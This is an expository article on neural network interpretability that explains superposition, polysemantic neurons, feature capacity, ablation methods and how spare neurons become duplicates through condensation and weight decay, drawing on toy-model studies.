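# Scarce and Spare Capacity in Neural Networks: Superposition, Duplicate Features and What Ablation Measures

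## Features, capacity and the removal of components

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside those layers until the outputs are good enough, but nobody specifies the intermediate steps. Interpretability researchers try to work out those steps afterwards. They look for the properties of the input that a network represents, called features, and for the parts of the network that carry them. Features and parts seldom match one to one. A network with too little room for the features it needs can pack several of them into the same parts, while a network with room to spare can carry the same feature in several parts. Both arrangements complicate the usual test of what a part is for, which is to remove it and see how the output changes.

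### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

In its simplest form, a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry, so its output is σ(Wx + b). A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of such a layer. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation. The activations of a layer's n neurons form a vector in n-dimensional space, and n is the layer's width. A network's depth is its number of layers.

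Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of layer alternate in updating it. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token's vector to another's. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, consists of neurons and processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

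A neuron in a transformer has an input side and an output side. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes its contribution as a·c. The activation a depends on how well the incoming vector matches the neuron's input weights, and c is a fixed direction in the residual stream. Whatever the input, the neuron can only add more or less of that direction. Neurons, heads and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that an experimenter can remove individually.

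### Features as directions

No definition of "feature" is universally accepted. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, excludes properties that a network has found but people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. For most purposes, a feature can be defined more loosely as a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space.

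If the feature "is written in French" has direction w₁ and the feature "mentions a dog" has direction w₂, a French text about a dog produces the vector f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the two features. With d features, the vector is the sum of all d terms fᵢwᵢ, most of which are zero. A later layer can recover a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product is exactly fᵢ. If they are not at right angles, it also includes contributions from some of the other features.

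*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single line. Most of the theory still starts from the single-line picture because it fits enough cases.

Another important property of a feature is how rarely it occurs. Its sparsity is the probability that it is zero on a given input. The feature "mentions a dog" is very sparse, since most texts do not mention dogs.

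### Five features in two dimensions, two features in ten neurons

A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If a task has five useful features, the network must either drop three of them or let directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem. When every feature was active all the time, the networks gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, they stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five, as the spokes of a regular pentagon. The last two arrangements are examples of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Capacity is scarce when a network has more useful features than it can store without overlap.

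Superposition causes interference, the error that one feature introduces into the reading of another. Levine calculates it for the pentagon, where neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the dot product with direction 1 is 1.31 instead of 1. With features 1 and 3, whose spokes are 144 degrees apart, it is 0.19, so the reading of feature 1 is nearly lost. Sparsity makes this tolerable. If each feature is independently absent from 99 inputs in 100, then on an input that contains feature 1 the other four are all absent about 96 percent of the time. Feature 1 still produces false readings for the others, but these are at most 0.31. Adding a slightly negative constant before a ReLU removes them, though it also shrinks the true value somewhat.

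Interference also occurs in larger networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a case in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection only makes the predictions worse, and it probably exists because thousands of tokens and features have to share a stream of 256 dimensions.

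Now take the opposite case, a layer of ten neurons with only two features to represent. One neuron per feature would be enough, which leaves eight over. This leftover room, after the network has represented every useful feature, is spare capacity. The eight extra neurons might stay silent, or they might join in, so that five neurons respond to French and five to dogs. If the five French neurons all feed the same later computation, they are duplicates. Something close to this happens in practice. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks (2021)* reports that in wide enough image classifiers, large random groups of neurons in the last hidden layer each contain the information of the whole layer, and differ from one another only by small, independent noise.

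A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, is poor evidence of scarce capacity. Superposition produces such neurons, since five features cannot each have one of two neurons to themselves, but so do other things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and the features do not interfere with each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists a further possible cause, which would reflect spare capacity. Noise during training can encourage a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons, which then pick up more than one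 feature each. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### Capacity is several resources

So far "room" has meant dimensions in one example and neurons in the other. In the broad sense, capacity is the room a network has for features. For a single feature, it is the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself, between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues count seven distinct quantities that the literature calls capacity, including the ratio of features to dimensions, the width a method needs to recover the features, the number of distinct messages a vector can represent at finite precision, and the number of new functions a layer can compute. The differences matter because a network can have plenty of one kind of capacity and little of another.

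Transformers can have far more neurons than dimensions in the stream through which those neurons communicate. The main model in Oskin's study has the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, and a stream 768 dimensions wide. It therefore has 36,864 neurons, or 48 for every dimension of the stream. The ratio is higher in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers typically outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Such a model could easily have too few dimensions but more neurons, heads or entire layers than it needs.

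Counting neurons shows where a shortage of dimensions is possible, but not whether one exists, because neurons are not features. A stream is crowded only if the model has more useful features to send than the stream has dimensions, and many of those neurons might be sending the same information, or very little. Oskin found that the GPT-2-sized model used only about a quarter of the width of its stream, and the same quarter at every depth.

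### Why copies belong to components

Suppose that two neurons both respond to the same feature, so that each has activation f when the feature has strength f. The first writes into the stream along direction u, the second along direction v. What arrives in the stream is

fu + fv = f(u + v).

A single neuron writing along u + v would have left the same vector, as would three neurons whose directions add up to u + v. An analyst who has only the vector will find one feature in one direction and cannot tell how many copies produced it. To count the copies, one has to examine the weights and activations of the components that wrote the vector, or intervene on those components.

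The argument holds exactly only if the two neurons are exact copies. If they make independent errors e₁ and e₂, the stream receives f(u + v) + e₁u + e₂v, and the errors add a faint second dimension of variation as long as u and v point in different directions. Even then, two noisy copies of one feature can look the same in the vector as one clean feature alongside a weak, unrelated signal.

Whether two neurons are copies also depends on the later neurons that receive their output. A later neuron with input direction r receives f(r·u + r·v). If r is at right angles to v, the second neuron contributes nothing to it, so the two are not copies for that later neuron. Whether an experimenter finds duplication also depends on the size of the component removed. Removing individual neurons can reveal two duplicates in the same layer, but removing the whole layer takes out both at once and shows no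 duplication.

### Removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value and measuring the change in the output. A replacement is necessary because, as Oskin observes, a transformer has no null value that represents a component's absence. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs; Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

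Zero is often a strange value to substitute for a component's output. Imagine a head whose output along some direction sits at 5 and rises to 6 when a rare feature is present, so that only the last unit is related to the feature. Zero ablation removes all 6, and the later layers, which always received about 5 in training, now receive a value they were never trained on. Mean ablation sets the output to roughly 5 and removes only the signal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust (2024)* describes mean and resample ablation as deleting information that "varies" across inputs and preserving what is constant.

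The choice of replacement value matters more when more of the network is removed. Oskin ablated the components behind a prediction, and the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. When Oskin instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, but in only 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Much of a model's internal computation lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition, so the test overstates how well the remaining components can produce the prediction on their own.

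Researchers must also choose which consequences of the removal to count. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use the distinction between total and direct effects from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components recompute in response. The direct effect is the change when every other component stays fixed at its original value, so that only the ablated component's addition to the residual stream differs. Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect on a logit is easy to compute. With the final normalisation factor held constant, it is the change in the component's output multiplied by the unembedding.

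Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron B responds to A's output by adding another 2. Removing A lowers the logit by 3 directly and by 5 in total. If B instead responds to A by subtracting 2, the direct effect is still 3 but the total effect is 1. If B does nothing while A is working but adds 3 when A's output is missing, the total effect is zero.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and most layers. They had expected the total effect to be larger usually, since an ablation can also disrupt computation in later layers. The two effects do not always diverge like this. *Successor Heads (2023)*, a study of attention heads that continue ordered sequences, argues that the direct effect was the largest part of what those heads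 did. A claim that a component is "important" therefore means little unless the reader knows which effect the experimenter measured.

The result of an ablation is ambiguous even when researchers choose the replacement value and the measured effect carefully. A component whose removal does damage may carry many features, only some of which mattered. Removing a component may also change nothing because many other components carry the same feature, a case of what philosophers call overdetermination.

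## How scarce capacity leads to overlapping features

An ablation is hard to interpret when the removed component carries several features at once. The best-understood reason training would produce such a component is a shortage of capacity, and the clearest demonstration is the toy model in which Elhage and colleagues found the pentagon. The model is small enough that we can work out on paper when storing an extra feature is worth the interference it causes.

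### A network that compresses a list and restores it

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy network has only m dimensions, fewer than n, and compresses the list into a shorter vector:

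h = Wx.

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. To restore the list, the network takes the dot product of h with every column, adds a constant bᵢ to each result and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error over the training inputs,

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. The loss contains no separate term for overlap. Directions overlap only if overlapping makes the restored list more accurate.

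Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. They used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. At every sparsity, the linear version kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The best estimate of a dropped feature is its average value, which the constant bᵢ supplies. The ReLU version also kept only the top five when every feature was always active. As sparsity rose, it began to store extra features in shared dimensions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at high sparsity.

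### Why the ReLU makes overlap cheap

Up to some simplification, the loss of the linear version is

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length, and the second grows with every overlap, whether the dot product is positive or negative. In a linear network, once every dimension is in use, the increase in the second sum always cancels the gain from an additional feature, so overlap gives no net benefit.

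The ReLU changes the second sum. Suppose feature i is active at strength 1 and all others are absent. The reading for an absent feature j is then ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ). If the dot product is negative and bⱼ is zero, the ReLU returns zero, which is correct. Two features whose directions are more than 90 degrees apart therefore cause no error in each other's readings, as long as they appear one at a time. A slightly negative bⱼ can also cancel a small positive dot product.

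The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The network stores them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. The network fails only when both are on, because h is then zero and it reads both as off. This happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². A network that stores only the first feature and always reads the second as off has an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is one-fiftieth as large. This result depends on the ReLU as much as on the rarity of the features. The best linear reading of the same h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the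 features are.

The same reasoning explains why, as sparsity rises, a network with two dimensions for five features first stores two of them, then four in two opposite pairs, and then all five in a pentagon. When all five are always active, overlap causes errors on every input, so storing only two gives a lower total error. The opposite pairs come next because a plane has room for at most four directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, so four is the most features it can hold without positive interference. A fifth feature forces some directions closer together, so storing it reduces total error only when features are rarer still.

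In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart. In a larger run with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that as they raised the sparsity, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near one half over a wide range instead of falling smoothly. The 2m limit probably explains this result.

The best arrangement of features can change suddenly. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged as a pentagon and made one gradually rarer. The directions of the other four moved towards that of the rare feature, stretching the pentagon. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. The switch happens where the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by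 step, did not easily move the model from one arrangement to the other, so the researchers trained each model several times and kept the best run.

Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. Features that always appeared together ended up at right angles when there was room, while features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. This fits the two-feature example, where errors occur only when both features are on.

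### Capacity as a budget

To express how much room a feature has, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. If no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, the numerator and denominator are equal and the capacity is 1. Every overlap increases the denominator and so lowers the capacity. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention.

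For a pentagon of directions with length 1, the numerator is 1. The denominator is the sum of 1 for the feature itself, 0.31² for each of its two neighbours and 0.81² for each of the two features on the far side (squaring removes the sign). This gives 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the five features together use exactly two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity, which they called "dimensionality", and found that features in their 400-feature model clustered at a few values, including the fractions in the last four rows of the table below.

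| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dimension of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, so a network has a limited total to divide among its features. The best division depends on each feature's marginal return, which is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. If one feature had a higher return than another, moving some capacity to it would lower the loss. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal return, which the paper writes as λ. A feature whose return is still above λ when it has a full dimension keeps that dimension, and a feature whose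 return is below λ even at zero capacity receives none.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that a feature benefits more from the first tenth of a dimension than from the last. With increasing returns, splitting a dimension between two equal features is worse than giving all of it to one of them. Every feature then gets a capacity of either 0 or 1, and there is no superposition.

Scherlis and colleagues calculate when each case applies in a second toy model, where the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ². The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

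(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a quantity is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. Kurtosis multiplies the penalty for misrepresenting features but not the penalty for overlap, so the overlap penalty becomes relatively small when features are sparse. This holds even though the model has no ReLU to filter out interference.

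When k is above 3, the optimal allocation gives a whole dimension to each feature with an importance above λ, nothing to those below 2λ/(k − 1), and part of a dimension to those in between. For example, features that are zero 95 percent of the time and otherwise take one of two opposite values have a kurtosis of 20, so they share dimensions if their importance is between about 0.1λ and λ. A feature with an importance of 0.5λ receives 0.44 of a dimension. This range narrows as k falls and disappears at k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

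The ReLU model shows part of the same pattern. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit of interpretability methods, Bal trained it with 32 features in eight dimensions, at 95 percent sparsity and with steadily decreasing importances. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. With only eight dimensions available, most of those 22 must have shared dimensions with other features.

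A network can also drop features that are just as important as the ones it stores. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on 10,000 features of equal importance and equal frequency, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks still split the features into two groups, one stored as vectors of roughly equal length and the other hardly stored at all. At every width, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so the narrow ones were both dropping features and overlapping the rest. Networks above a critical width stored all 10,000.

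Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the loss from omitting a feature with the loss from storing it among thousands of others. The first does not depend on the network's width, but the second falls as the network gets wider. The critical width grows roughly as the number of active features times the logarithm of the ratio of all features to active ones. For their example, that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The split between identical features suggests that a very small share of a dimension is nearly worthless, because interference swamps the signal. If so, marginal returns would increase at first and diminish only later.

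### A narrow network with dense inputs

The kurtosis threshold implies that a network can be short of capacity without storing features in superposition. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* They trained a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher" with one hidden layer of k neurons. Each teacher neuron responds to its own direction in the input, these directions are all at right angles to each other, and the output is the unweighted sum of the neurons. The student has the same form but only n < k neurons. The inputs follow a normal distribution in every direction, so every teacher neuron is active on practically every input.

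A student neuron could copy one teacher neuron or stand in for a group of them by pointing in their average direction. For neurons with the smooth, S-shaped activation function erf, Şimşek and colleagues prove that in the best combination of copying and averaging, all student neurons but one copy a teacher neuron each, and the last one averages the remaining teacher neurons.

With a teacher of eight neurons and a student of four, three student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the fourth averages the other five. The paper's formula gives an error of about 0.072 for this arrangement, compared with about 0.093 if each student neuron averaged two teacher neurons. Averaging works well here because erf is nearly linear for typical inputs, and a sum of linear functions is also linear, so one neuron can approximate it.

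The averaging neuron responds to five teacher neurons, so it is polysemantic if each teacher neuron counts as a feature. It passes on only the sum of the five, and no later layer could separate them, so it is not an example of superposition. The ReLU toy model has a similar solution. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension. When both features are important and frequently active, their directions can become nearly identical, and the network then stores something close to their sum.

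The theorem ranks only combinations of copying and averaging, and it assumes erf neurons and a teacher whose neurons all count equally. In simulations, training reached the predicted solution from every random start when the student had less than about 46 percent as many neurons as the teacher. Above about 60 percent, it always reached a different solution, in which every student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. Results with ReLU neurons were similar but less exact. Şimşek and colleagues kept the input distribution fixed, so their experiments cannot show that density prevented superposition. The model of Elhage and colleagues provides better evidence for this, because changing only the sparsity raised the number of stored features from two to five.

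### A network with room for every feature

If a shortage of dimensions causes features to overlap, the overlap should disappear when there are as many dimensions as features. Bal tested this with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions, at seven levels of sparsity from 0 to 99 percent, with three random starts for each. In every run, each feature had its own dimension and the reconstruction error was close to zero.

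In the first attempt, which trained for 1,500 steps, about 8 percent of the features appeared to share dimensions at 95 percent sparsity, and about 82 percent did at 99 percent. Bal suspected that training had stopped too early, since a feature that is almost always absent rarely provides any signal for adjusting its direction. Extending the training to 8,000 steps removed the overlap completely. An experimenter who stopped at 1,500 steps could have concluded that sparsity causes superposition even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

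Bal's results for narrower networks need more caution. With 160 always-active features in 20 dimensions, the audit classifies every feature as having its own dimension, which is impossible. Its measure of capacity omits a normalising factor that appears in the formula of Scherlis and colleagues, so a direction that has shrunk almost to nothing can score 1, and dropped features may count as having a whole dimension. This doesn't affect the test with equal numbers of features and dimensions, because a reconstruction error near zero means that the network dropped no features.

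The missing factor also explains the possible third regime Bal describes, between sharing and dropping. With 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99 percent sparsity, every feature scored only 0.08, although its direction vector was long. The formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives about 0.11. Splitting 20 dimensions equally among 160 features would give each 0.125, so this looks like ordinary sharing among many features.

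### Polysemantic neurons without scarcity

Bal's test shows that one kind of toy network stops overlapping features once it has room for all of them, but its individual neurons may still respond to several features each. The toy model's loss depends on W only through the dot products between its columns, which stay the same if all the columns rotate together. A fully trained network with 20 features in 20 dimensions can therefore have its feature directions at any angle to the coordinate axes, and most rotations make the coordinates of h polysemantic without causing interference.

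Rotation can explain polysemantic neurons better in some layers of larger models than in others. In the residual stream of a transformer, as in the toy model, a rotation does not change what the model computes if the surrounding weights compensate for it. Bereska and Gavves conclude that calling the coordinates of such a space neurons is meaningless. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the directions changes what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

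Accidents of training can mix features even in feed-forward layers. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show with theory and experiments that this can happen when a network has ample neurons for all its features. The weights are random before training, so the same neuron may happen to be the best starting point for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both connections, and regularisation (a penalty on, for example, large activations) or noise in the neurons can keep them in place.

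Even in wide layers, features often start out on the same neuron by chance. If each of 100 features started on a random one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, because there are 4,950 pairs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing one.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports an experiment that changed the starting point of training. When the neurons' constants b started at negative values, the trained networks had neurons about as specific to single features as those from the best run with a penalty on activations, and their loss was lower. The penalty raises the loss of polysemantic solutions, whereas the negative start leaves the loss function unchanged and only leads training to a different solution. At least some of the polysemantic neurons in these toy models were therefore not necessary for good performance.

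A third possibility is that mixed solutions are more numerous. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight pairs. One neuron per pair would have been enough, with eight to spare. Instead, the network used overlapping groups of neurons for the pairs. Inputs 3 and 11 used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while inputs 9 and 13 used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 responded to four of the eight pairs.

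Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping groups because they far outnumber non-overlapping ones. If each neuron may serve at most one of the eight pairs, it has nine options, and 16 neurons have 9¹⁶ or about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations. If each neuron may serve any subset of the pairs, it has 256 options, and the total is about 3 × 10³⁸. This count is rough because most of these combinations would not solve the task, and having more solutions of one type does not prove that training is more likely to reach them. Adler and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more evidence or a proof.

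In this network, unlike in a rotation, the feature directions themselves overlap. The two groups above share neurons 0 and 6, so their directions are not at right angles, and one pair of inputs can partly activate the other pair's neurons. But the network has 16 neurons for only eight pairs. If the eight directions are linearly independent, a linear readout can separate them exactly, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. Overlapping directions are therefore not sufficient evidence of scarce capacity either.

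The case for scarce capacity as the main cause is provisional because no one has yet measured the share of each cause in trained models. Shi and colleagues note that Bereska and Gavves adopt it as a working hypothesis. The observation it is meant to explain is also less certain than it looks. Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others that found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for actual neurons. To show that a trained layer is in superposition, researchers would have to recover more features from it than it has dimensions.

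## How spare neurons become copies

When a layer has more neurons than useful features, the spare neurons can stay silent or duplicate others. Several neurons can divide the work of one without changing the network's output or increasing the usual penalty on large weights, so the loss alone does not determine whether copies appear. That depends on how the neurons' weights change during training.

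### Splitting one neuron into several

A neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the next layer, where w includes the constant b as an extra entry. Two neurons can replace it if both have input weights w and their output weights a₁ and a₂ add up to a. They always have the same activation, so together they contribute exactly what the original did. This works for any activation function and any number of copies.

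A neuron usually feeds several later neurons. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, point out that the weight of each connection can be split differently between the copies. If the original neuron fed two later neurons with weights 4 and 6, one copy could feed them with weights 3 and 1, and the other with weights 1 and 5. In the extreme case, one neuron has weights 4 and 0, and the other has 0 and 6. Those two neurons respond identically to every input but are not copies, because they feed different later neurons.

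The copies of a ReLU neuron need the same input direction but not the same input length, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight therefore leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. For instance, two copies with half the original input weights can replace the neuron if both keep its output weight a.

### What a copy costs under a weight penalty

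Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding an L2 penalty to the loss, a constant times the sum of all squared weights. This penalty does not necessarily eliminate copies, even though every extra neuron has weights of its own.

It does not. A single neuron adds ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² to the sum of squares. Now split it into k neurons and divide both the input and the output weights of each by √k. Each neuron then contributes

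(a/√k) · ReLU(w·x/√k) = (1/k) · a · ReLU(w·x),

and k of them restore the original output. Their squared weights add up to

k · (‖w‖²/k + ‖a‖²/k) = ‖w‖² + ‖a‖²,

which is what the single neuron cost. The total is the same for one neuron, five or five hundred. The shares need not be equal either. A copy that supplies a fraction p of the output has both sets of weights scaled by √p, and the fractions add up to 1. So the penalty fixes neither the number of copies nor how they divide the work.

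Weight decay does penalize other arrangements. Call the product ‖w‖·‖a‖ a neuron's amplitude. Since ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² is never less than 2‖w‖·‖a‖, the lowest possible penalty for a neuron is twice its amplitude. Splitting a neuron doesn't raise this minimum, because the amplitudes of the copies add up to that of the original. Two neurons with the same input direction and opposite output weights together contribute nothing, but both have amplitude, so weight decay shrinks them away. The penalty is also higher when copies write in different directions. If two copies write at right angles to each other and their outputs must add up to a vector of length 1, each needs an output of length 0.71. Their combined amplitude is 1.41, so the penalty is 41 percent higher than for one neuron.

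Splitting a neuron without raising the penalty also depends on the ReLU's scaling property. Shrinking a tanh neuron's input weights changes the shape of its response, so all k copies must keep w at full length, and their squared weights sum to k‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/k. This sum is lowest when k is about ‖a‖/‖w‖. For a tanh neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 4, the squared weights sum to 17 without copying and 8 with four copies, so copying lowers the penalty.

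### Why neurons settle on the same directions

Training produces copies through condensation, the tendency of neurons in the same layer to gather into groups with similar outputs. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes this process.

Their simplest example is a layer of 100 ReLU neurons that learns a function of one variable,

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(2(x + 0.3)) − ReLU(1.5(x − 0.4)) + ReLU(0.5(x − 0.8)).

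Four neurons would be enough, one for each term. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 1/10,000. During training, the neurons turned towards a few isolated directions, and the number of these directions grew as the fit improved. Some neurons never moved because their output was zero on every training input, so they received no gradient. This is one way for spare neurons to stay inactive.

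The neurons group together because of a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network unchanged, so all neurons in the layer follow the same equation of motion. If the layer has many neurons and the equation has only a few stable points, many of the neurons must end up at the same point.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, write the equation out for a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let eᵢ be the network's current error on training example i, and let φ(xᵢ, θ) be the response to that example of a neuron with direction θ and input weights of length 1. Averaging their product over the n examples gives a curve,

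q(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ φ(xᵢ, θ),

which measures how strongly a neuron in direction θ correlates with the error. A neuron with output weight a and input weights of length r then turns at the rate

dθ/dt = −2 (a/r) q′(θ).

Each neuron has its own a, r and θ, but they all share the curve q. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards its minima, and those with negative output weights turn towards its maxima. The paper proves that the curve has at most 4n minima and maxima in total, where n is the number of training examples. With four examples, there are at most 16 directions for any number of neurons to turn towards. With a million examples the limit is four million, so condensation on large datasets would require the curve to have far fewer minima and maxima than the bound allows.

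Small initial weights help because the network's output starts near zero. The error then stays almost exactly the negative of the target until the weights have grown. Meanwhile, the curve hardly changes, so the neurons have time to turn. When the initial weights are large, a wide network can fit the data by changing every weight a little, so the neurons keep roughly the directions they started with.

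In theory, the border between these two kinds of training depends on the scale of the initial weights. Suppose a layer of m neurons starts with input and output weights of standard deviation 1/mᵍ. As m goes to infinity, the relative change in the input weights shrinks to zero if g is below 1/2 and grows without limit if g is above 1/2. The named initialisation schemes in common software use the border value, g = 1/2, so condensation in ordinary networks is a tendency that other settings can strengthen or weaken. Xu and colleagues warn in their overview against expecting extreme cases everywhere. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on the large ImageNet dataset, they found clear groups among the filters of the last convolutional layer but much weaker ones in the first.

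Splitting also suggests why the number of groups grows. Splitting a neuron in a narrow network whose gradient is zero produces a wider network whose gradient is also zero. But even if the narrow network is at a local minimum, the wider one may still be able to reduce its error, because the two copies can move apart. A group of copies can therefore divide when a second direction would reduce the error. This would continue until no further direction helps, and the neurons still grouped together would be the spare ones.

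### Weight decay after a large start

Very small initial weights make training slow, since they take a long time to move away from zero. Weight decay can produce condensation without such small initial weights, and so can dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

The weight-decay study by Xu and colleagues, from October 2026, follows 200 ReLU neurons that learn a function with two bends from four examples. The initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.12, large enough for the network to fit the data with hardly any change in direction. Training then went through three stages:

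1. Within a few hundred updates the network fitted the four examples, while the neurons still pointed in all directions.
2. Until about update 16,000, weight decay reduced the neurons' amplitudes, and their directions began to narrow.
3. From there to update 80,000 the amplitudes hardly changed, and the neurons closed in on two main directions. The angle spanned by each group shrank roughly exponentially.

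In a control run with the same large initial weights and no weight decay, the network fitted the data just as fast, but the neurons stayed scattered.

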